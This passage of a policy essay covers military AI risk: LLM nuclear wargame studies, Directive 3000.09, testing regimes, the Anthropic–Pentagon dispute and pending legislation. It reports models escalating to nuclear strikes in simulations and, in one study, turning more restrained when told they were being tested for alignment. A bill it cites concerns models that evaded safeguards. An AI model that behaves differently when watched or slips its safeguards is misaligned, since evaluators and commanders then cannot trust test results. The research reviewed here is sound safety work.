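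Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with flashing lights to stop them.

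Sagan found many near misses like this and concluded that Perrow's theory fit the record better. Defenders of the other theory can reply that none of the near misses led to a nuclear explosion. The record does not settle the argument, because Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen eventually, but not when.

The theories lead to different recommendations for military AI. Perrow's suggests loosening the coupling, for instance with a fixed delay between the damage report on one strike and the approval of the next. Maven tightens it by turning damage reports into a new target list within minutes. The Berkeley research suggests that a disciplined force could keep the speed if crews had years to learn how their equipment fails. A carrier's catapults and arresting wires change slowly, but Hegseth wants new AI models fielded within 30 days of release. Part of what crews had learned would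 become outdated with each new model, so even the optimistic theory gives little support to fielding AI this fast.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command center near Moscow, had only minutes to advise his superiors. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people on board.

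Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which had entered service only the year before. By later accounts, the Soviet Union had rushed them into use. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the alert.

Petrov later said he was about 50 percent sure the warning was false. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have rejected the warning, so we can't claim that he alone prevented a war. But the case combines competitive pressure, an immature system and an error that could have spread.

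False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because people are more likely to believe them. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 10,000, only about 9% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises the chance to one in 100, about 91% are. An officer who thinks the risk is that high will probably believe the alarm, but if the chance is still one in 10,000, the alarm is probably false.

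Petrov knew how the United States would probably begin a war, which the satellites did not measure. A modern language model would have that information too, and might well have advised caution. But AI could also make the officer's job harder. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation, reinforce leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

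### The first war games with language models

Researchers cannot test how AI behaves in a real nuclear crisis, so they use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each game, one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. It could choose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. Each model played ten games from each of three opening situations.

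All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move toward peace in any situation. They tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. Two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, never used nuclear weapons. When the game began peacefully, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, used them in about 7%. GPT-4-Base is a poor guide to products in use, and the other models are long out of date.

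*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president in a confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of six.

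GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. The simulated teams hardly argued, and they behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths".

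The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither had a clear effect on the experts' choices, which is also worrying.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, including one each against a copy of themselves. The two sides in each game were fictional nuclear powers modeled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. On every turn, each side assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

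At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost to both rivals when the game had no stated time limit. When the final turn was stated, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. The games with deadlines also had particular storylines, such as a threat to the regime's survival, which may explain part of the change.

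Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and an accident turned it into all-out war. One of those actions was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a wider nuclear campaign that GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who chooses a step just short of all-out nuclear war can therefore still cause one by accident.

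Which models played each other also mattered. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played a different scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Testing one model alone would reveal little about how fast a crisis between two models might escalate.

The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action each turn usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The players faced no real consequences, and the script gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk. The 95% figure comes from only 21 games with no human players, so it is evidence of how these models play this game but only weak evidence of what they would advise a real president.

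### Do the prompts explain the results?

The wording and rules of a test make an enormous difference, as the results for one model, GPT-5.2, show:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | In fewer than 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Compete with another model for territory | In 17% of its games |
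| Payne, deadline | The same, with a known last turn | In all of its games |
| Oranium game, in English | Win against an enemy that cannot strike back | In all of its runs |

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in the first row, is the most careful of these tests. It tested eight models on 151 situations written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers about escalation, but the models recommended nuclear threats far more often, up to 22% of the time. They chose a threat or a strike in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

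The last row comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models advised one side in a contest over a fictional resource, oranium, with instructions to win. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory at no risk, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was already winning. In the same situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time when prompted in English and never when prompted in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

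In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that this sensitivity is an advantage because users can control it. They ran a version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to consider ways to calm the situation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

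Their fix is easy to apply and probably worth using, but they tested it on only one weak model, and the escalation score still rose during the game. If 50 extra words can make a model less aggressive, other wording can have the opposite effect. A staff officer in a hurry may write "we must win by Friday" without considering that the phrase could make the model more likely to escalate.

A prompt can also make a test misleading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war, and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while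 civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models with it. An armed force that tests a model in an obvious safety exam may therefore see more restraint than the model will show in use.

In wargames played by AI models, the model acting as referee can also cause escalation. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists this among five ways such games can fail, because the same kind of model both proposes actions and decides their results. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described each day's events, so some of the tension may have come from its descriptions. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports on a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a border dispute, and concludes that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

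### No state lets a model decide

No government is known to have put a language model in charge of starting a war or using nuclear weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the benchmark the company built with CSIS, also says AI should not make nuclear decisions. Experiments in which a model governs a country are therefore unrealistic.

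Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to advise leaders than replace them, and that this would be safer, but they worried that leaders might come to follow the advice with little thought. A president might see only three options that staff drew up with a model's help, and never the model's output itself. If one of those options is a nuclear threat, it may look more normal than it otherwise would.

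Unstable advice is a more immediate problem. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in at least one answer and something milder in another. Two officers could ask the same question, get opposite recommendations and each believe that the advice supported their view. More consistent models would not necessarily give less escalatory advice, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

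These findings would matter most if every planning staff used the same model, because a president who consulted ten staffs might then hear the same view from all of them.

### People escalate too

The fairest comparison is with people in the same situation, but most of the experiments, including those by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, had no human players. In the Taiwan game, the 214 experts often made the same choices as the models, though the models were more reluctant than the experts to shoot first.

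Solopova and colleagues compared six AI models with groups of graduate students who had played the same games, three of which involved international tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The increase was moderate for the students and largest for Gemini and Claude. Depending on the model, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. A model that chooses as people do at the start of a crisis may therefore stop doing so as the crisis develops. However, students in a classroom may also choose differently from heads of government.

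Some signs suggest that machines escalate more than people. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Lamparth and colleagues cite research finding that nuclear use in US military war games rose when older computer models replaced human players. Leaders have also avoided nuclear war in every real crisis since 1945, though Payne points out that this may be partly luck. The experiments are good evidence that models can be erratic advisers, but only weak evidence that they are more prone to escalate than people.

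People may also escalate because of what they believe about AI. In a war game run by Schneider, players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, along with a warning that nobody knew how well or for how long it would work. Many players ignored the warning and used the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do this. Leaders who overrate a new AI system could make the same mistake, even if the system never recommends an attack.

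## Rules and testing within a state

A government cannot stop its rivals from rushing to field AI, but it can set rules for its own forces that reduce the resulting risks. These rules can require testing even when a force wants a system early, keep AI away from tasks that expose its weaknesses, or limit the damage from undetected errors. All of them take time to follow, and officials in a hurry will try to waive rules that take too long.

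### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, a January 2023 rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. In an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, a person assesses the area and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

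The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

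Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials verify that the tests were realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that someone will monitor it in use. A new version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved.

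Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals but still have to meet the testing requirements. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised defenses that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden attack. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003 would probably count as supervised defenses, so senior review would not have covered one of the best-known cases of people trusting a machine too much.

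The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals when there is an "urgent military need". The system must still be tested, but no senior official then has to verify that the tests took place. Under a law passed in December 2025, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than planned.

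Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. On errors alone, the directive is fairly demanding, because it requires realistic tests however quickly a program moves. Its main weakness is that the department trying to move quickly also writes the rule, applies it and grants the waivers. It is hard to judge how much the approvals slow programs, since the Pentagon does not seem to publish how long they take.

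### Why targeting software can fall outside the directive

The directive applies only to weapons, and the Maven Smart System doesn't fire anything. CSIS would treat some targeting software as a weapon. Maven as it works today closely fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which covers systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and rank the ones selected, as long as an operator decides what to attack. If Maven were reclassified as a weapon, it would have to meet the directive's testing requirements but still wouldn't need senior approval.

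The exemption therefore depends on the operator's decision, which is a weak safeguard if the operator has little time and no independent information.

A force can also move a weapon into another category without changing its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. If a unit removed that step, the drone would become an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders from doing this without approval.

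A unit that follows the rules can still be unsure what they allow. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, whereas "any tank of this model" would not. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they may, the commander has approved an attack on tanks that nobody has yet identified, and the drones might find a different unit's tanks or mistake a farmer's tractor for a tank.

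AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several steps of it are harder still to place in the directive's categories. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some lawmakers want to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Requiring three senior officials to approve every version of a planning tool would be unworkable if the tool is updated monthly. Extending only the duty to test would close most of the gap in the rules and take much less time.

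### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so the new version was due on September 3. It does not appear to have become public by early December. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued the new version without publishing it. Congress should already know which, because a fiscal year 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change. For everyone else, the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy.

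The memorandum directs Hegseth to account for fast-changing AI and to make sure that systems respect the chain of command, but it does not specify whether the update should be stricter or looser. An update could follow these instructions by adding tests for AI agents or by removing approvals that take too long.

### Independent testing that commanders cannot waive

Officials are most tempted to waive a safeguard when they are under the most pressure. In 1985, after finding damage to the seals in a space shuttle booster, NASA imposed a constraint meant to stop launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. A manager then waived it for flight after flight. In January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing seven people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process "normalization of deviance". Each safe return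 made the damage look more acceptable, although the seals were no safer.

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators recommended that only a separate engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, be allowed to grant waivers of technical requirements. Under a similar rule for military AI, an independent tester could approve an exception in an emergency, but a commander or program manager who was running late could not. Of the domestic remedies, this one most directly addresses the premise that early fielding means less testing.

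The worked example of two states choosing whether to test gives a rough estimate of what a state loses by testing. If a state loses 30 from an accident of its own, always testing leaves it 0.5 worse off than rushing, whatever its rival does, but reduces the expected harm to outsiders by 15. A state that gives foreign civilians even a small weight would therefore gain from binding itself to test, without waiting for a treaty. If it loses only 10 from an accident, testing alone leaves it 3.5 worse off, so the case for testing is weaker but still good if the state gives outsiders much weight. The 0.5 and 3.5 figures leave out any losses from delay.

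Past experience suggests that testing need not cause long delays. GAO found in 2015 that the operational test office's oversight had led to few serious disputes and only limited cost increases and delays. But GAO looked mostly at conventional weapon programs, which are not updated every month as AI systems can be.

US law already bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate production before operational testing is complete. This limit works for aircraft, because a factory needs years to build a fleet, but it works badly for software, which a company can copy to every unit overnight.

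A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office had already lost most of its civilian staff.

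Testing could also become less independent. A Senate bill summarized by PolicyRisk would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems and make its commander the main authority for their operational tests. That would probably speed up testing, since the same organization would have the machines, the crews and the ranges. But the officer in charge of the tests would also have promised other commanders working systems by a certain date.

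### Staged fielding and re-testing

A force can test lethal uses strictly and other uses less strictly. In staged fielding, it first uses a system where mistakes do little harm, watches how it performs, and moves it to more dangerous work only after it passes harder tests. The table uses the earlier rule that showing a failure rate is below *p* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The acceptable failure rates in the table are invented, and a real force would need to set its own.

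| Use | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without a failure | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting paperwork | 1 in 20 | 60 | Less than a day |
| Sorting images for analysts | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| Recommending targets to officers | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| Choosing targets without approval | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |

With these numbers, a force could start using a new model in its offices within days of release. Testing the model for recommending targets would take the full 30 days that Hegseth allows, and a weapon that chooses its own targets could get about one new model a year. Strict rules for lethal uses would hardly slow down most of GenAI.mil's users, which is a good answer to the complaint that testing holds back adoption in general. But a commander who wants a better targeting model this week would still have to wait.

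When a force introduces a model in stages, starting with low-risk work, early faults waste clerical time instead of killing people. The force also gathers evidence about the model's reliability, but that evidence does not transfer well to later stages. A model may write accurate supply reports for a year without encountering a decoy, and that record is of little use in judging whether it can tell a clinic from a barracks.

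A system can also move to a later stage without anyone deciding to move it. A model that a force approved for summarizing intelligence reports will rank targets if an officer asks it to. Each approval should therefore cover a particular use, and the software should block other uses or at least record them. These controls take almost no time to use once engineers have built them.

Re-testing after updates is harder. The directive requires extra tests for each new or revised "operating state", which suits a weapon with modes that engineers can list, such as searching, tracking and firing. A language model has no such list, so testers have to sample its behavior again after every change.

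A single score is not enough to judge whether a new model can safely replace an old one. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 40. The new model is better overall, but it may have fixed 35 of the old failures and added 25 new ones. Officers who had learned where the old model went wrong will probably catch fewer of these new failures, because they have never seen them. Testers who run both models on the same images can list the new failures and warn the officers before the switch.

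The US Food and Drug Administration saves time by letting the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Once the agency accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. An armed force could do the same for retraining a recognition model on new terrain, because it can foresee the need. It would be harder to write such a plan for replacing one company's frontier model with another's.

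### Legal review of new weapons

In a weapons review, military lawyers determine whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States is not a member but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, a complete review before fielding, and a review of modifications.

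One of the main questions is whether forces can aim the weapon at military targets and spare civilians. The answer hardly depends on where the war is for a rifle, but for a weapon that recognizes its own targets, it may depend on the background in the image. Maven's algorithms worked well in the desert but not in the Philippines. If a weapon used similar algorithms, lawyers who saw only the desert results might approve it for a place where it was close to indiscriminate.

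Legal review depends on the quality of the tests behind it. A review can stop a weapon whose known errors are too dangerous for civilians, but lawyers can't discover a fault that testers missed. Most governments also keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't check how often a review has stopped or changed a weapon.

A legal review takes less time than testing, unless every model update counts as a modification that requires a new review. Lawyers could save time by approving a weapon within stated limits, such as a maximum error rate and a type of terrain, and reviewing it again only when an update or a new deployment takes it outside those limits. The phrase "means or method of warfare" arguably covers targeting software too, but a state that disagrees can skip the review.

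### Limits in contracts and the Anthropic dispute

A company can also use its contract to prohibit uses of its model that it considers too dangerous. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the two were still in dispute in October 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which conflicted with Anthropic's terms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Months of negotiations failed over two exceptions Anthropic wanted, one for the mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, according to the company's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026).

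The weapons exception was largely about errors, while the surveillance exception concerned misuse. Anthropic argued that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It also argued that such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that do not yet exist. Anthropic says it offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

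The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military wanted to use the technology legally and would not let a company dictate limits, according to an Associated Press report reposted by Slashdot. One good reason for this position is that Congress and the president, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Another is that a commander needs to know before an operation that the software will not reject an instruction halfway through.

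Ford (2026) reports in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that military officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to make Anthropic comply. On February 27, Hegseth said he was having Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two legal powers.

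Courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, according to *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026).

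A supplier's limits have two advantages as a safeguard against errors. The company that trained a model usually knows its faults better than the buyer does, and a limit on one use does not delay the others. But a limit lasts only as long as the buyer has no alternative. In May, eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies are in much the same position as the two states in the worked example, because a company that insists on caution can lose the business to one that does not. A supplier may also be unable to see how officers use its model on a classified network.

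"Any lawful use" would protect people better if the law covered AI more fully. In the United States, much of the restraint on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by ASIS International, thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set guidelines on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

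The two sides might also have found it easier to agree on a technical limit than on a ban. Aircraft makers specify the loads and speeds their planes can withstand, and air forces do not see this as interference in policy. A contract could similarly state the conditions and error rates at which a model is fit to select targets, and leave independent testers to decide whether the model meets that standard. Such a limit would not have resolved the argument over surveillance.

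### Three views of assurance

These remedies all provide assurance, but people who agree that AI makes mistakes still disagree about how much a force needs. In his January strategy, Hegseth treats test requirements largely as a source of delay that should give way when speed matters more. This is reasonable when mistakes have minor consequences or the equipment already in use is poor, as with hand-steered drones.

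Under the Pentagon's older policy on Responsible AI, assurance is meant to speed up adoption by earning users' trust. There is some support for this, since West Point cadets trusted an aid more when it was described as well tested, although they trusted it even when it was wrong. But a lack of assurance has not deterred many people. Maven gained users rapidly in 2026 even though the AI office began the year with most of its Responsible AI posts unfilled. Commanders may be more careful about weapons than about software on a screen. Still, testing needs a purpose beyond earning trust, because a persuasive sales demonstration can earn trust too.

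In a 2025 paper on safety and national security, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI models used by the military should meet the same kind of risk threshold that societies set long ago for nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems. They say AI companies have used talk of an arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, and that people outside the industry should have a say in how much risk to life is acceptable. In a 2024 paper with Meredith Whittaker, they concluded that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. That separation would end Hegseth's plan to field each new frontier model within 30 days.

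A strict threshold would be very hard to meet. In civil aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in 1993. Engineers address the problem partly by analyzing the design and adding independent backups. Nobody can yet analyze a large neural network in the same way, so applying the aviation standard would keep frontier models out of any role in which a single mistake would kill someone.

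Supporters of military AI can fairly object that human targeting also falls far short of that standard. If software made half as many errors per strike as people do, banning it until it was nearly perfect would lead to more deaths. But copies of one model can all fail together, which people seldom do, so a force should demand a lower error rate from the model than from the officers it replaces.

The dispute is partly about who chooses the acceptable error rate. Directive 3000.09 already refers to a military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. Under that standard, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk. Measuring the error rate is not enough, since the Israeli army reportedly measured Lavender's and used its lists anyway. Khlaaf and West are right that if only the people who want the system choose the threshold, it will probably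 be too loose.

### A British aircraft that was safe on paper

Britain has long required military equipment to have a "safety case," a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft with a safety case about a year old caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the deaths. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the contractor left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganization for distracting the defense ministry from safety. The pattern resembles the recent cuts to US test oversight,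 although no foreign rival was involved in the Nimrod case.

In response, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. This is close to the independent testing that critics want for military AI. But the ministry created the authority only after a disaster with British victims, whose families could demand an inquiry. The families of people killed abroad by a targeting error have much less influence on the government responsible.

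Britain issued a rulebook for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers every kind of AI, so it avoids the gap in American rules between weapons and decision support. But it relies heavily on designated senior officers within each part of the ministry, and the Nimrod case is a reason to doubt that internal checks are enough when budgets are tight and everyone believes the system works.

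### What Congress has passed and is weighing

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. A force that adopts a new model every month would go through about two dozen between the law's passage and the 2028 deadline. Basumallik and colleagues also note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a specialized tool for a targeting cell of 20 people would not, even though its errors could be far more serious than an office chatbot's.

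Congress has been negotiating stronger rules for fiscal year 2027. The Senate committee's draft would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by changing its own policy. It would also require that operators be able to intervene and that systems keep records of how the software selected targets. Those records would make it possible to find out what a system like Maven had recommended before a strike such as the one on Minab. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting.

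The committee endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. Its draft does not say what would happen to the waiver for urgent military need. If the waiver survives, the Pentagon could still set aside the new law's requirements in an emergency.

The House committee's draft was less detailed. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomy and required the new policy to include procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for each use of force. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee lists a program for reporting AI incidents near one for deploying models rapidly. The Senate draft similarly includes a repository for failures and near misses. Incident reports do not delay fielding, and they would help most with faults shared by many copies of a system. But reporting comes too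 late for the people harmed by the first failure, and a unit can report only the errors it notices.

Individual senators have proposed other rules. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A bipartisan bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have seven days to report a serious new fault and 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of a model. The bill would help offices like the one in the Air Force that could not get enough information from its suppliers, but it would not require anyone to test a model before using it.

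Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a new version of the 2027 defense bill on December 8 and still have differences to settle. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on an alternative testing route for certain programs. An alternative route could improve the testing of software that changes every month, or simply reduce testing, depending on who decides when a program has passed.

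## Agreements between states

A government that tests its AI carefully may fear that its rivals won't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist regulating their own forces for fear of losing a strategic advantage. Similar fears led Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to decide in 2025 to leave the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and was laying mines in Ukraine. They had kept the ban for more than a decade, but gave it up once war with Russia seemed possible. Directive 3000.09 would be even easier to abandon, since it is only Pentagon policy.

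### What an agreement would have to change

An agreement could make testing more attractive by penalizing states that rush. In the worked example of two states choosing whether to test, a state that loses 30 from an accident of its own gains 0.5 by rushing, so a penalty worth more than 0.5, such as lost trade, would make it test. But if a state that rushes has only a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be worth more than 5. If the state loses only 10 from an accident, it gains 3.5 by rushing. With the same 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must then be worth more than 35, which is three and a half times the military advantage the two states are competing for.

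Better information can help when a government overestimates its rival, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s. But some race models predict that close rivals take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities.

Trust matters because states deal with each other repeatedly. Even without a formal penalty, each state may keep testing its systems as long as it expects the other to do the same and both know that cheating would end the agreement. How long this lasts depends on how quickly they can detect cheating, and quick detection is the main difficulty with software.

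### Voluntary commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states agree to have lawyers review military AI, to have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and to train people to resist automation bias. They also agree to test systems rigorously throughout their lives and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible measures against errors, but the declaration is not legally binding and nobody checks whether states follow it. The February version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

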